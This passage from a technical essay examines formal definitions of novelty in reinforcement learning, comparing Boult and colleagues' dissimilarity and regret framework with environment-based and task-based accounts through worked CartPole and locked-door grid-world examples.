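1. An agent that is optimal in w acts in w'. At step t it observes x'ₜ and chooses the action a∗ₜ.
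2. The function set(w, x'ₜ) gives the original world the same observed values, so that the cart and pole are in the same position and moving in the same way. The hidden values, such as gravity, stay as they are in w. The second use of set does the same for w'.
3. The function next applies the action a∗ₜ in each world and moves time forward by one step.
4. The perceptual operator, obs, keeps only what the agent can observe of each result.
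5. The formula squares the difference, and E averages it over the steps of the run and over starting positions.

The result is the average squared error an agent makes when it predicts the changed world using the rules of the original one. The preprint's text describes this average, but its formula omits it. The score is asymmetric because the agent is optimal in w, while its path comes from w'.

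World dissimilarity uses the same formula but leaves out obs, so it also compares hidden values. If gravity is 9.8 in one world and 12 in the other, that difference adds to the score at every step, whatever the agent does. This brings back the dependence on units that the formula for observations was meant to reduce.

### What the CartPole agent lost

Boult and colleagues tested the formula with an agent they call near-optimal. The agent simulates each possible push one step ahead and picks the one that should leave the pole closest to upright. It judges the outcome almost entirely by the pole's angle and ignores the cart's position. It never adapts, so its simulations keep using the original values of gravity and the other parameters.

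Boult and colleagues varied the force of a push and the sideways force on the cart, averaging over 20 starting positions. In both cases, dissimilarity rose as the true value moved away from the one the agent assumed. But reasonable changes to the push, gravity or the length of the pole did not affect the agent's reward, which surprised them. A sideways force lowered the reward, and a stronger one lowered it more.

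This is likely because the agent only has to decide which of two pushes is better. If a push has a force of 15 instead of 10, the agent misjudges how far the pole will move but still chooses the better push. But with a sideways force of 6 to the right, a push to the right has a net force of 16 and a push to the left only 4. The agent expects 10 either way, so it chooses the wrong push in some positions.

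At the extremes, performance falls for another reason. A very weak push can't counter gravity, a very strong one immediately throws the pole past its limit, and a sideways force above 10 overpowers every push. No agent can do better in those worlds, so there is no regret, as with the faulty lock in the door example.

Boult and colleagues use regret to distinguish harmless novelties from harmful ones, but their notation needs care. They write the old agent's regret in the new world as the regret of a∗ₜ, the optimal action. Regret subtracts the loss of the optimal action, so this expression is always 0 if both actions are optimal in the same world. Here a∗ₜ has to be the action that was best in the original world, and the loss subtracted has to be that of the best action in the changed world.

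The loss also has to include effects far enough in the future. In CartPole, it is 1 if the pole or cart goes out of bounds "in the next time steps" and 0 otherwise. If the loss in the door example counted only the next step, every action would have the same loss after the key swap, because an agent with the yellow key earns nothing at the next step whatever it does. The regret would then be 0, although the agent never reaches the goal. With long-run values, each action the agent takes is worth 0.09 less than the best one. The discounted sum of these differences is 0.09/(1 − 0.9) = 0.9, the same regret found earlier.

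### The formula applied to the door

Boult and colleagues' formula can be applied to the five changes whose regrets we calculated earlier, although they do not apply it to a grid world themselves. A world state consists of the keys in the agent's hand and the rules for keys and lock, and the agent observes only those keys and whether it has reached the goal. We cannot subtract "yellow key" from "goal", so we define the difference between two next states as 0 if they are the same and 1 if they are not.

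After the key swap, the old agent first takes the yellow key, which has the same result in both worlds. It then tries the door, which leads to the goal in M but leaves the agent where it is in M', so the difference is 1. The agent repeats the attempt forever, so the average difference approaches 1. The figures are the same for the two-key door, because the old agent again stands at a closed door with the yellow key.

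With the unlocked door, the agent still takes the yellow key and opens the door. Both steps have the same result in M and M', so the dissimilarity is 0. It is also 0 for the dropped key, because the agent never takes the blue key.

Because the faulty lock involves chance, we can measure dissimilarity at each step as half the L1 distance between the two worlds' next-state distributions. An attempt with the yellow key always succeeds in M and succeeds half the time in M', so the distance is 0.5. It is 0 when the faulty lock is compared with itself, and the same as before when nothing happens by chance. If we instead drew a next state at random from each world and checked whether they matched, the draws would differ half the time for M and M', but also for the faulty lock and itself. Boult and colleagues state that two states from the same world always have zero dissimilarity, which is true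 of CartPole's deterministic physics but not of these random draws. An episode takes three steps on average, one to fetch the key and two at the door, so using half the L1 distance, the dissimilarity is (0 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3 = 0.33.

The last column of the table shows how the framework labels each change if the agent notices nothing. These labels assume that the dissimilarity threshold is below 0.33, the regret threshold is below 0.1, and world regret equals observation regret.

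| Change | Dissimilarity | Regret | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key swap | 1 | 0.9 | Ignored |
| Two-key door | 1 | 0.81 | Ignored |
| Unlocked door | 0 | 0.1 | Imperceptible ignored |
| Faulty lock | 0.33 | 0 | Ignored managed |
| Dropped key | 0 | 0 | Managed imperceptible |

Dissimilarity and regret are therefore independent in this example. The faulty lock resembles the stronger push in CartPole, because the agent's predictions fail but its choice of action is still the best one. The unlocked door is the reverse case, since the agent predicts accurately but misses an opportunity. The formula gives the unlocked door the same score as the harmless dropped key because it measures changes only along the old agent's path.

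The label "imperceptible" is misleading for the unlocked door. Boult and colleagues' example is a second cart and pole that the agent can't observe and that never touch the first. No action would reveal a change in them, but trying the door once without a key would reveal that it is unlocked. The label may also depend on what the agent is compared with. If observation regret compares it with the best agent that has had the same experience, the observation regret is 0, because nothing in that experience suggests trying the door, while the world regret is 0.1. The change is then a nuisance novelty as well.

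Boult and colleagues predict that novelties will be harder to handle when world dissimilarity and observation dissimilarity do not match. Making lava safe is such a change, because an agent that walks around the lava never sees a difference. DreamerV2 failed to find the shortcut across the lava, which fits the prediction, but PPO and WorldCloner found it.

The definitions also cause a problem with timing. The record Eₜ₋₁ contains every world state up to the previous step, and states from the same world have zero dissimilarity, so only the first state of M' after the key swap can be novel. By the time the agent has fetched the yellow key and found that it doesn't work, the record already contains states of M', so the closed door no longer counts as a novelty. If the agent reported a novelty at that point, it would be a faux novelty. Limiting the record to states from before the change would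 solve the problem. Boult and colleagues do describe novelty as dissimilarity from "the experience of some non-novel worlds", but their definitions don't include that restriction.

### Would another measure find the unlocked door?

One possible fix is to take an agent that is optimal in M' and run it in M, rather than running the old agent in M'. An agent that learned with the door unlocked tries to open it immediately. This leads to the goal in M', but in M nothing happens and the agent keeps trying, so the dissimilarity is 1.

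However, the reversed measure does not detect the two-key door. An agent that learned to fetch both keys also succeeds in M, where the yellow key is enough to open the door. Each of the agent's steps has the same result in both worlds, so the dissimilarity is 0.

Another option is to change the reference agent. Boult and colleagues say that an arbitrary agent can be used when no optimal one is available, but the score then depends on which agent is chosen. An agent that picks each of the three actions with probability 1/3 eventually visits every state. The last column of the next table gives this agent's score in M', the total difference over many episodes divided by the total number of steps.

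| Change | Regret | Old agent in M' | New agent in M | Random agent in M' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key swap | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.13 |
| Two-key door | 0.81 | 1 | 0 | 0.07 |
| Unlocked door | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.17 |
| Faulty lock | 0 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Dropped key | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

The random agent detects all five changes, including the harmless one. Its scores are a poor measure of regret. The unlocked door has the highest score although it causes little regret, and the faulty lock, which causes none, scores higher than the two-key door. A threshold of 0.05 would screen out the dropped key here, but only because the random agent happens to encounter that change rarely.

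Using both optimal agents works better. If the rewards for each transition are the same in both worlds and neither agent meets a changed transition, each policy is worth the same in both worlds. Both gaps in Lobel and Parr's bound on regret are then 0, so the regret must be 0. With rewards unchanged, any change with positive regret therefore gives a positive score in at least one direction, as the table shows for the first three changes. But a change can score above 0 without causing regret, as the faulty lock does in both directions.

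The argument fails if the rewards change. Suppose opening the door with both keys earns 2 instead of 1. The regret is 1.62 − 0.9 = 0.72, but every action still leads to the same next state, so the dissimilarity is 0 in both directions. Including the reward in what the agent observes solves this, because the new agent fetches both keys in M, expects a reward of 2 and gets 1.

Like regret, the two-way measure requires an optimal policy for M', so an agent that has just encountered M' cannot use it. A designer who has such a policy can calculate the regret directly.

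Later work leaves the choice of measure to the researcher. Prijatelj, Ireland and Scheirer (2025), in *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty*, replace the three spaces with one general kind of space, with a set of possible states and a dissimilarity measure. Researchers can combine as many of these spaces as they need, for example one each for the world, the sensors and the agent. Prijatelj et al. say this is enough to measure novelty as long as the space and the measure capture "the novelty of interest". In the door example, somebody has to decide that unlocked doors are of interest before the measure can register one.

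In *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, a book from SAIL-ON's working group on novelty, Boult and Scheirer (2024) likewise call for a theory matched to each domain. Its chapters define separate measures for CartPole in two and three dimensions, images, handwriting, text and Monopoly. Boult and Scheirer argue in the preface that reinforcement learning is not enough for an agent to manage novelty, partly because it doesn't address detection. But better detection would not help the old agent at the unlocked door, because all its predictions there come true.

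## Is novelty a property of the environment or of the agent's experience?

Researchers disagree about whether an agent has met a novelty when the rules of its environment change but its experience doesn't. For example, someone might unlock a door while the agent goes on fetching the yellow key that used to open it. Boult and colleagues judge whether a world state is novel to a particular agent at a particular time by comparing it with the states that agent has experienced. Molineaux and colleagues define novelty as the difference between two environments, so on their account it doesn't depend on any agent's experience or on a particular time.

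### A transition the agent never tries

Suppose the door becomes unlocked after episode 1,000 and the agent first tries it without a key in episode 1,500. Boult and colleagues let the researcher choose the dissimilarities for the world and for observations. We can call two world states dissimilar if the door is locked in one and unlocked in the other. For observations, we can call a situation dissimilar from the record if the agent's latest transition has never occurred before.

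| Moment | Do the environments differ? | World novelty | Observation novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| First state of episode 1,001 | Yes | Yes | No |
| From then until episode 1,499 | Yes | No | No |
| The agent opens the door without a key in episode 1,500 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Later episodes | Yes | No | No |

World novelty lasts for only one state, as it did after the key swap. Observation novelty comes 499 episodes late, and by then the agent has missed about 50 in reward. If the agent never tries the door, observation novelty never occurs.

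Boult and colleagues add that world states are indistinguishable if they differ only in regions the perceptual operator has not processed, but they don't specify who or what can't distinguish them. If only the agent can't, the unlocked door is still a world novelty. If the dissimilarity functions can't either, a door that nobody tries may not be a novelty of any kind.

An event can also be novel in the agent's experience when the environment has not changed. Suppose the lock in M has always had a 1 in 10,000 chance of jamming, and it jams for the first time in episode 1,200. M is the same as before, but the jam is novel in the agent's experience under a dissimilarity that counts jams. Conversely, if a designer swaps the keys, swaps them back, and then swaps them again, the last swap is the same transformation as the first, but the agent's record already contains the swapped world.

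### What a comparison of agents requires

Molineaux and colleagues prefer the environment-based definition because they want to compare agents. If novelty depends on experience, they argue, two agents face the same novelty only if they have had identical experiences. They accept that agent-centred definitions are useful for finding out how prepared an agent is.

The NovelGym experiments support treating novelty as a property of the environment. One of the changes they tested was a chest that allowed a shorter solution. The planning agents had no result for the chest because they never started to learn. An evaluator who scored agents only on changes they had noticed would leave these agents out. Defining novelty as a difference between the environments includes them, because they faced the same chest as the learning agents and missed the shorter solution.

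However, comparing two agents on the same change can be unfair if their prior training differed. Suppose one agent has trained only in M, while another has trained with both kinds of lock and knows that either key might fit. After the key swap, the second agent earns 0.729 in its first episode, like the earlier agent that knew the possible modes. The first agent earns 0 until it learns something new. The gap reflects the agents' prior training as well as how well they adapt. Balloch therefore also requires that the change be "previously unseen" and that the agent not have trained on the target process.

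Goel and colleagues combine the two ideas. They define a transformation of the environment without reference to an agent, then say it may introduce novelties for some agents, depending on their knowledge, perception and representations. If a designer flips the layout of a grid, the change is a novelty for an agent that relies on a fixed map, but may not be for one that senses its surroundings with LiDAR, a laser range finder. In the door example, if the two keys trade hooks, an agent that always goes to the left hook gets the wrong key, while one that looks for a yellow key still gets the right one.

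Novelty can be defined as a difference between environments without specifying when the change occurs, but testing an agent's response requires that time. Langley proposes measuring how long the agent takes to detect each change, starting when the environment changes, and how fast it improves after recognizing the change.

### Is a list of changes a closed world?

Boult and colleagues object to constructive theories on the grounds that a list of worlds and transformations is itself a closed world. This objection applies to any enumerable set of transformations, meaning any set whose members a program could list one after another, even if the list never ends.

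Such a list can certainly leave things out, but some omissions are harmless. Suppose a program lists every faulty lock whose chance of opening is a finite decimal. It never lists a lock that opens with probability 1/√2, or 0.70710678…. It does list one that opens with probability 0.7071, and the best values in the two worlds differ by about one millionth. (T-SAL, the language that Molineaux and colleagues use for transformations, accepts any real number, so on paper its transformations aren't even enumerable.)

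More serious omissions come from the vocabulary, as with the GPS failure that T-SAL can't describe. A dissimilarity function also has a limited vocabulary. It compares members of W, the set of allowed world states, which Boult and colleagues place in a space with a fixed number of dimensions and say could even be finite. If W records only which key fits a lock, it can't represent a lock that responds to a spoken password, so the function gives no score. By the standard of the incompleteness argument, this is also a closed world.

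One advantage of a dissimilarity function is that it can score cases nobody anticipated. If W includes an underwater vehicle's sensor readings, the function can score the readings produced by kelp on the propeller even if no designer thought of kelp, while a list of transformations that omits kelp would not cover them. This is a good reason to want such a function in a vehicle at sea, but researchers may still need lists to test the vehicle.

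Testing requires changes that researchers can specify and repeat. Langley points out that real environments offer few opportunities to inject novelty, and recommends simulators that read the details of the world from a file. He also wants results averaged over tens of trials, which is possible only if the change can be reproduced. If an agent's recovery time has a standard deviation of half its mean, the standard error is 50% of the mean with one trial and 10% with 25.

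A world isn't closed to an agent that hasn't seen the list of possible novelties, even if the designer has. But developers may learn what is on the list. They could train an agent on all eleven of NovGrid's sample novelties, and then none of them would be new to it. Molineaux and colleagues partly address this problem with a framework that can generate an unlimited number of transformations that no expert has chosen by hand.

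Langley (2022) argues in *Constraints on Theories of Open-World Learning* that the name "open-world learning" does not imply an entirely unconstrained problem, and that treating it as one is unrealistic. Learning always needs some inductive bias, meaning assumptions that limit which models the learner considers, and stronger assumptions usually let it learn from fewer examples. The agent's existing knowledge is one such bias, and it is reliable if the environment changes piece by piece.

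Boult and colleagues concede that a constructive model can be consistent with their definition, and their CartPole experiment shows how. They varied the force of a push and the sideways force over a range of values, which amounts to a list of transformations. Their formula takes two worlds as inputs and averages over time and starting positions, so the result isn't tied to a particular time and doesn't depend on the history of the agent under test. Although the result depends on a reference agent, it otherwise measures what Molineaux and colleagues call novelty, a difference between two environments.

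### Does NovGrid specify world novelty?

Balloch and colleagues describe NovGrid's ontology as a specification of Boult and colleagues' world novelties for sequential decisions, because they count everything except the agent's decision-making as part of the environment. Every change they consider is therefore a change in the world.

The two ideas match only under further assumptions. World novelty requires a dissimilarity measure, a threshold and a record of past states, and NovGrid has none of these. One could supply them by treating any two worlds with different transitions as dissimilar and testing only agents trained only in M. Each of NovGrid's changes to the transitions would then count as a world novelty when it first occurred. But for an agent trained with randomly chosen locks, the key swap would no longer be a world novelty, though it would still be on NovGrid's list.

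World novelty also depends on the task. *Handwriting Recognition with Novelty* (2021), which applies the framework to handwritten documents, describes world novelty in terms that sound close to the environment-based definition, as "actual novelty that exists in an environment". Yet in the paper, world novelty lies in the style of the handwriting when the task is to identify the writer, and includes a new background or material when the task concerns the document's appearance. The same document can therefore be novel for one task and familiar for the other.

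### Two meanings of "nuisance"

Balloch's dissertation offers a second way to connect the theories. It divides an MDP into a domain, {S, A, P}, and a task, {R, Π∗}, where Π∗ is the set of optimal solutions. Balloch says this division covers the novelties that Boult and colleagues define and extends beyond them. His first example is nuisance novelty, which he describes as a change to the domain but not the task. For Boult and colleagues, however, a nuisance novelty is one for which world regret and observation regret significantly disagree.

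The dropped key is a nuisance only in Balloch's sense. It changes P but not the optimal policy. World regret and observation regret are both 0 for an agent that follows this policy, so they don't disagree.

For the opposite case, suppose that before every episode somebody tosses a coin to decide which key will fit, and the agent can't see the result. An oracle that can see it fetches the right key and earns 0.9. Without seeing it, the best plan is to try the yellow key and then, if that fails, fetch the blue one. This earns

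0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.729 = 0.8145

An agent that follows this plan does as well as its observations allow, so its observation regret is 0. Its world regret is 0.9 − 0.8145 = 0.0855. If that difference counts as significant, the coin-toss lock is a nuisance in Boult and colleagues' sense. It is not a nuisance in Balloch's sense, because the optimal solution has changed.

| Change and policy | Does the optimal solution change? | World regret | Observation regret |
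|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped key, old policy | No | 0 | 0 |
| Coin-toss lock, best plan without seeing the coin | Yes | 0.0855 | 0 |
| Coin-toss lock, old policy | Yes | 0.45 | 0.3645 |

In the coin-toss world, world regret and observation regret differ by 0.0855 for both policies. World regret is the oracle's value minus the agent's, and observation regret is the value of the best plan without the hidden information minus the agent's. Subtracting observation regret from world regret cancels the agent's value and leaves the value of seeing the coin, which is the same for every policy. So although each regret describes an agent, a nuisance novelty defined by the difference between them is a property of the environment and its sensors.

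In Boult and colleagues' table of subtypes, though, the label "nuisance" does depend on the agent, because it applies only when one regret is above its threshold and the other is below. With both thresholds at 0.05, the coin-toss lock is a nuisance for an agent following the best plan, but not for one following the old policy, because both of that policy's regrets are above 0.05.

The two meanings reflect different concerns. Balloch warns that harmless changes can disrupt methods that look for change without considering its effect. Boult and colleagues warn evaluators to avoid nuisance novelties or allow for them when scoring. An evaluator who does neither may blame an agent for failing to use information it never had.

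Balloch's definition has two difficulties. First, he writes the reward as R(s, a), and the faulty lock halves the expected reward for trying the door, so the task has changed according to his formula even though the optimal solution is the same. Second, a change that leaves the optimal solution the same can still hurt an agent that hasn't learned that solution. For example, an agent that always fetches the yellow key, then the blue one, and opens the door when it has both earns 0.81 in M. With the dropped key, it has to go back for the yellow key and earns 0.729.

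### Changes to the reward

Balloch also says that his division can represent changes to the reward, which Boult and colleagues' theory cannot. If opening the door with both keys in hand now earns 2, the domain stays the same, but R and the optimal solution change, so the task has changed.

Boult and colleagues define novelty for a given task. If an evaluator replaces the task, the dissimilarities and thresholds may change with it, and scores from before and after are no longer comparable. But their CartPole world state includes the limits on the pole's angle and the cart's position, which determine when the agent incurs a loss. Reducing the permitted angle from 12 degrees to 6 therefore changes the world state as well as the reward. We could treat the door in the same way by including the reward for each combination of keys in the world state. The framework can therefore represent a change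 to the reward if someone has already made the relevant quantity part of the world, a step that Balloch's division doesn't need.

Balloch adds that a change in the approach to solving an MDP also changes the task. This is puzzling if Π∗ contains the truly optimal solutions, since they don't depend on the method used to find them. One explanation is the discount factor, which he leaves out of the MDP. When both keys earn 2, fetching both is worth 2γ² and fetching only the yellow one is worth γ, so fetching both is better if γ is above 0.5. If a designer lowers γ from 0.9 to 0.4, the best solution changes from fetching both keys to fetching one. This changes the task but not the world, so the division covers some changes that don't fit Balloch's definition of novelty as a change in the environment.

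Langley also raises the possibility that agents should revise their own goals. A drone with a damaged rotor may no longer be able to achieve some of its objectives, and he asks whether it should then change the value it places on them. He compares the drone to an injured Olympic runner who takes up golf or coaching. Neither Balloch's division nor the CartPole example covers this case, because the designer sets the reward in both.

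### When the agent's actions determine its data

In transfer learning for classifiers, a domain consists of the possible inputs X and their distribution P(X), and a task consists of the possible labels Y and the probabilities P(Y | X). Balloch replaces these definitions because an agent collects its data by acting, rather than receiving a fixed sample of independent inputs.

The door example shows why the original definition fails. In M, an agent following the old policy makes half its decisions with no key and half with the yellow key. An agent that acts at random makes 25% with no key, 12.5% with only the yellow key, 25% with only the blue key and 37.5% with both. Because their input distributions differ, the classifier's definition puts the two agents in different domains, although both are in M. If somebody unlocks the door, the first agent's distribution stays the same, so by that definition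 its domain has not changed. Defining the domain as {S, A, P} correctly puts both agents in the same domain and treats unlocking the door as a change to it.

Experience-based novelty depends on actions in the same way. Suppose episodes now begin with the blue key in the agent's hand. This situation is new to the old agent, which has never held only the blue key, but it is one of the most familiar situations for the random agent. Their records differ because they explored differently, even if both spent the same time in M.

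Mistakes also have different consequences for a classifier and an agent. A classifier that mislabels 1% of its images still gets 99 of every 100 right on average, because a mistake on one image doesn't affect the next. Suppose an agent picks up the wrong key in 1% of episodes, and trying the wrong key jams the lock permanently. Over 100 episodes, the agent opens the door only about 63 times on average, because one mistake keeps the door shut in every later episode. Boult and colleagues' framework can represent the jam, since it includes a transition function, but the loss would have to cover all later episodes.

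### One kind of space instead of three

Later attempts at unification use more general terms. *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning* distinguishes weak, semi-strong and strong forms of open-world learning, and calls for systems that can detect, characterize and adapt to "structurally unexpected environmental changes". The phrase combines the two positions, because the changes are to the structure of the environment but are unexpected only relative to someone's expectations.

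Prijatelj and colleagues (2025) make the observer explicit. They replace the separate world, observation and agent spaces with one general kind of space, and they informally describe novelty as "something that is unknown to another thing at a moment in time". An indicator function returns 1 if an event is in the set known at that moment and 0 if the event is novel. The known set may belong to the agent or to an evaluator with its own record.

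Both positions fit this scheme, depending on which transitions we include in the known set. If the set contains the transitions the agent has experienced, opening the door without a key is novel only the first time the agent does it. If it contains every transition possible in M, the same event is novel every time it happens. The scheme makes the disagreement easier to state, but the researcher still has to choose the set.

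Prijatelj and colleagues also connect novelty with the hypotheses an agent is considering. If the observations rule out every hypothesis, the right one must be missing from the set. Suppose the agent considers two hypotheses, that the yellow key fits and that the blue key fits, and somebody installs a lock that neither key opens. Once the agent has seen both keys fail, it knows it needs a new hypothesis.

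The paper allows for predictors whose actions affect the world, but focuses on those whose outputs don't affect what they observe. It then examines how many observations a predictor needs before it can accept one hypothesis or reject them all. For an agent at the door, that number depends on its actions. Under the old policy, it tries the yellow key repeatedly and never fetches the blue one, so it never gets the observation that would rule out the second hypothesis.
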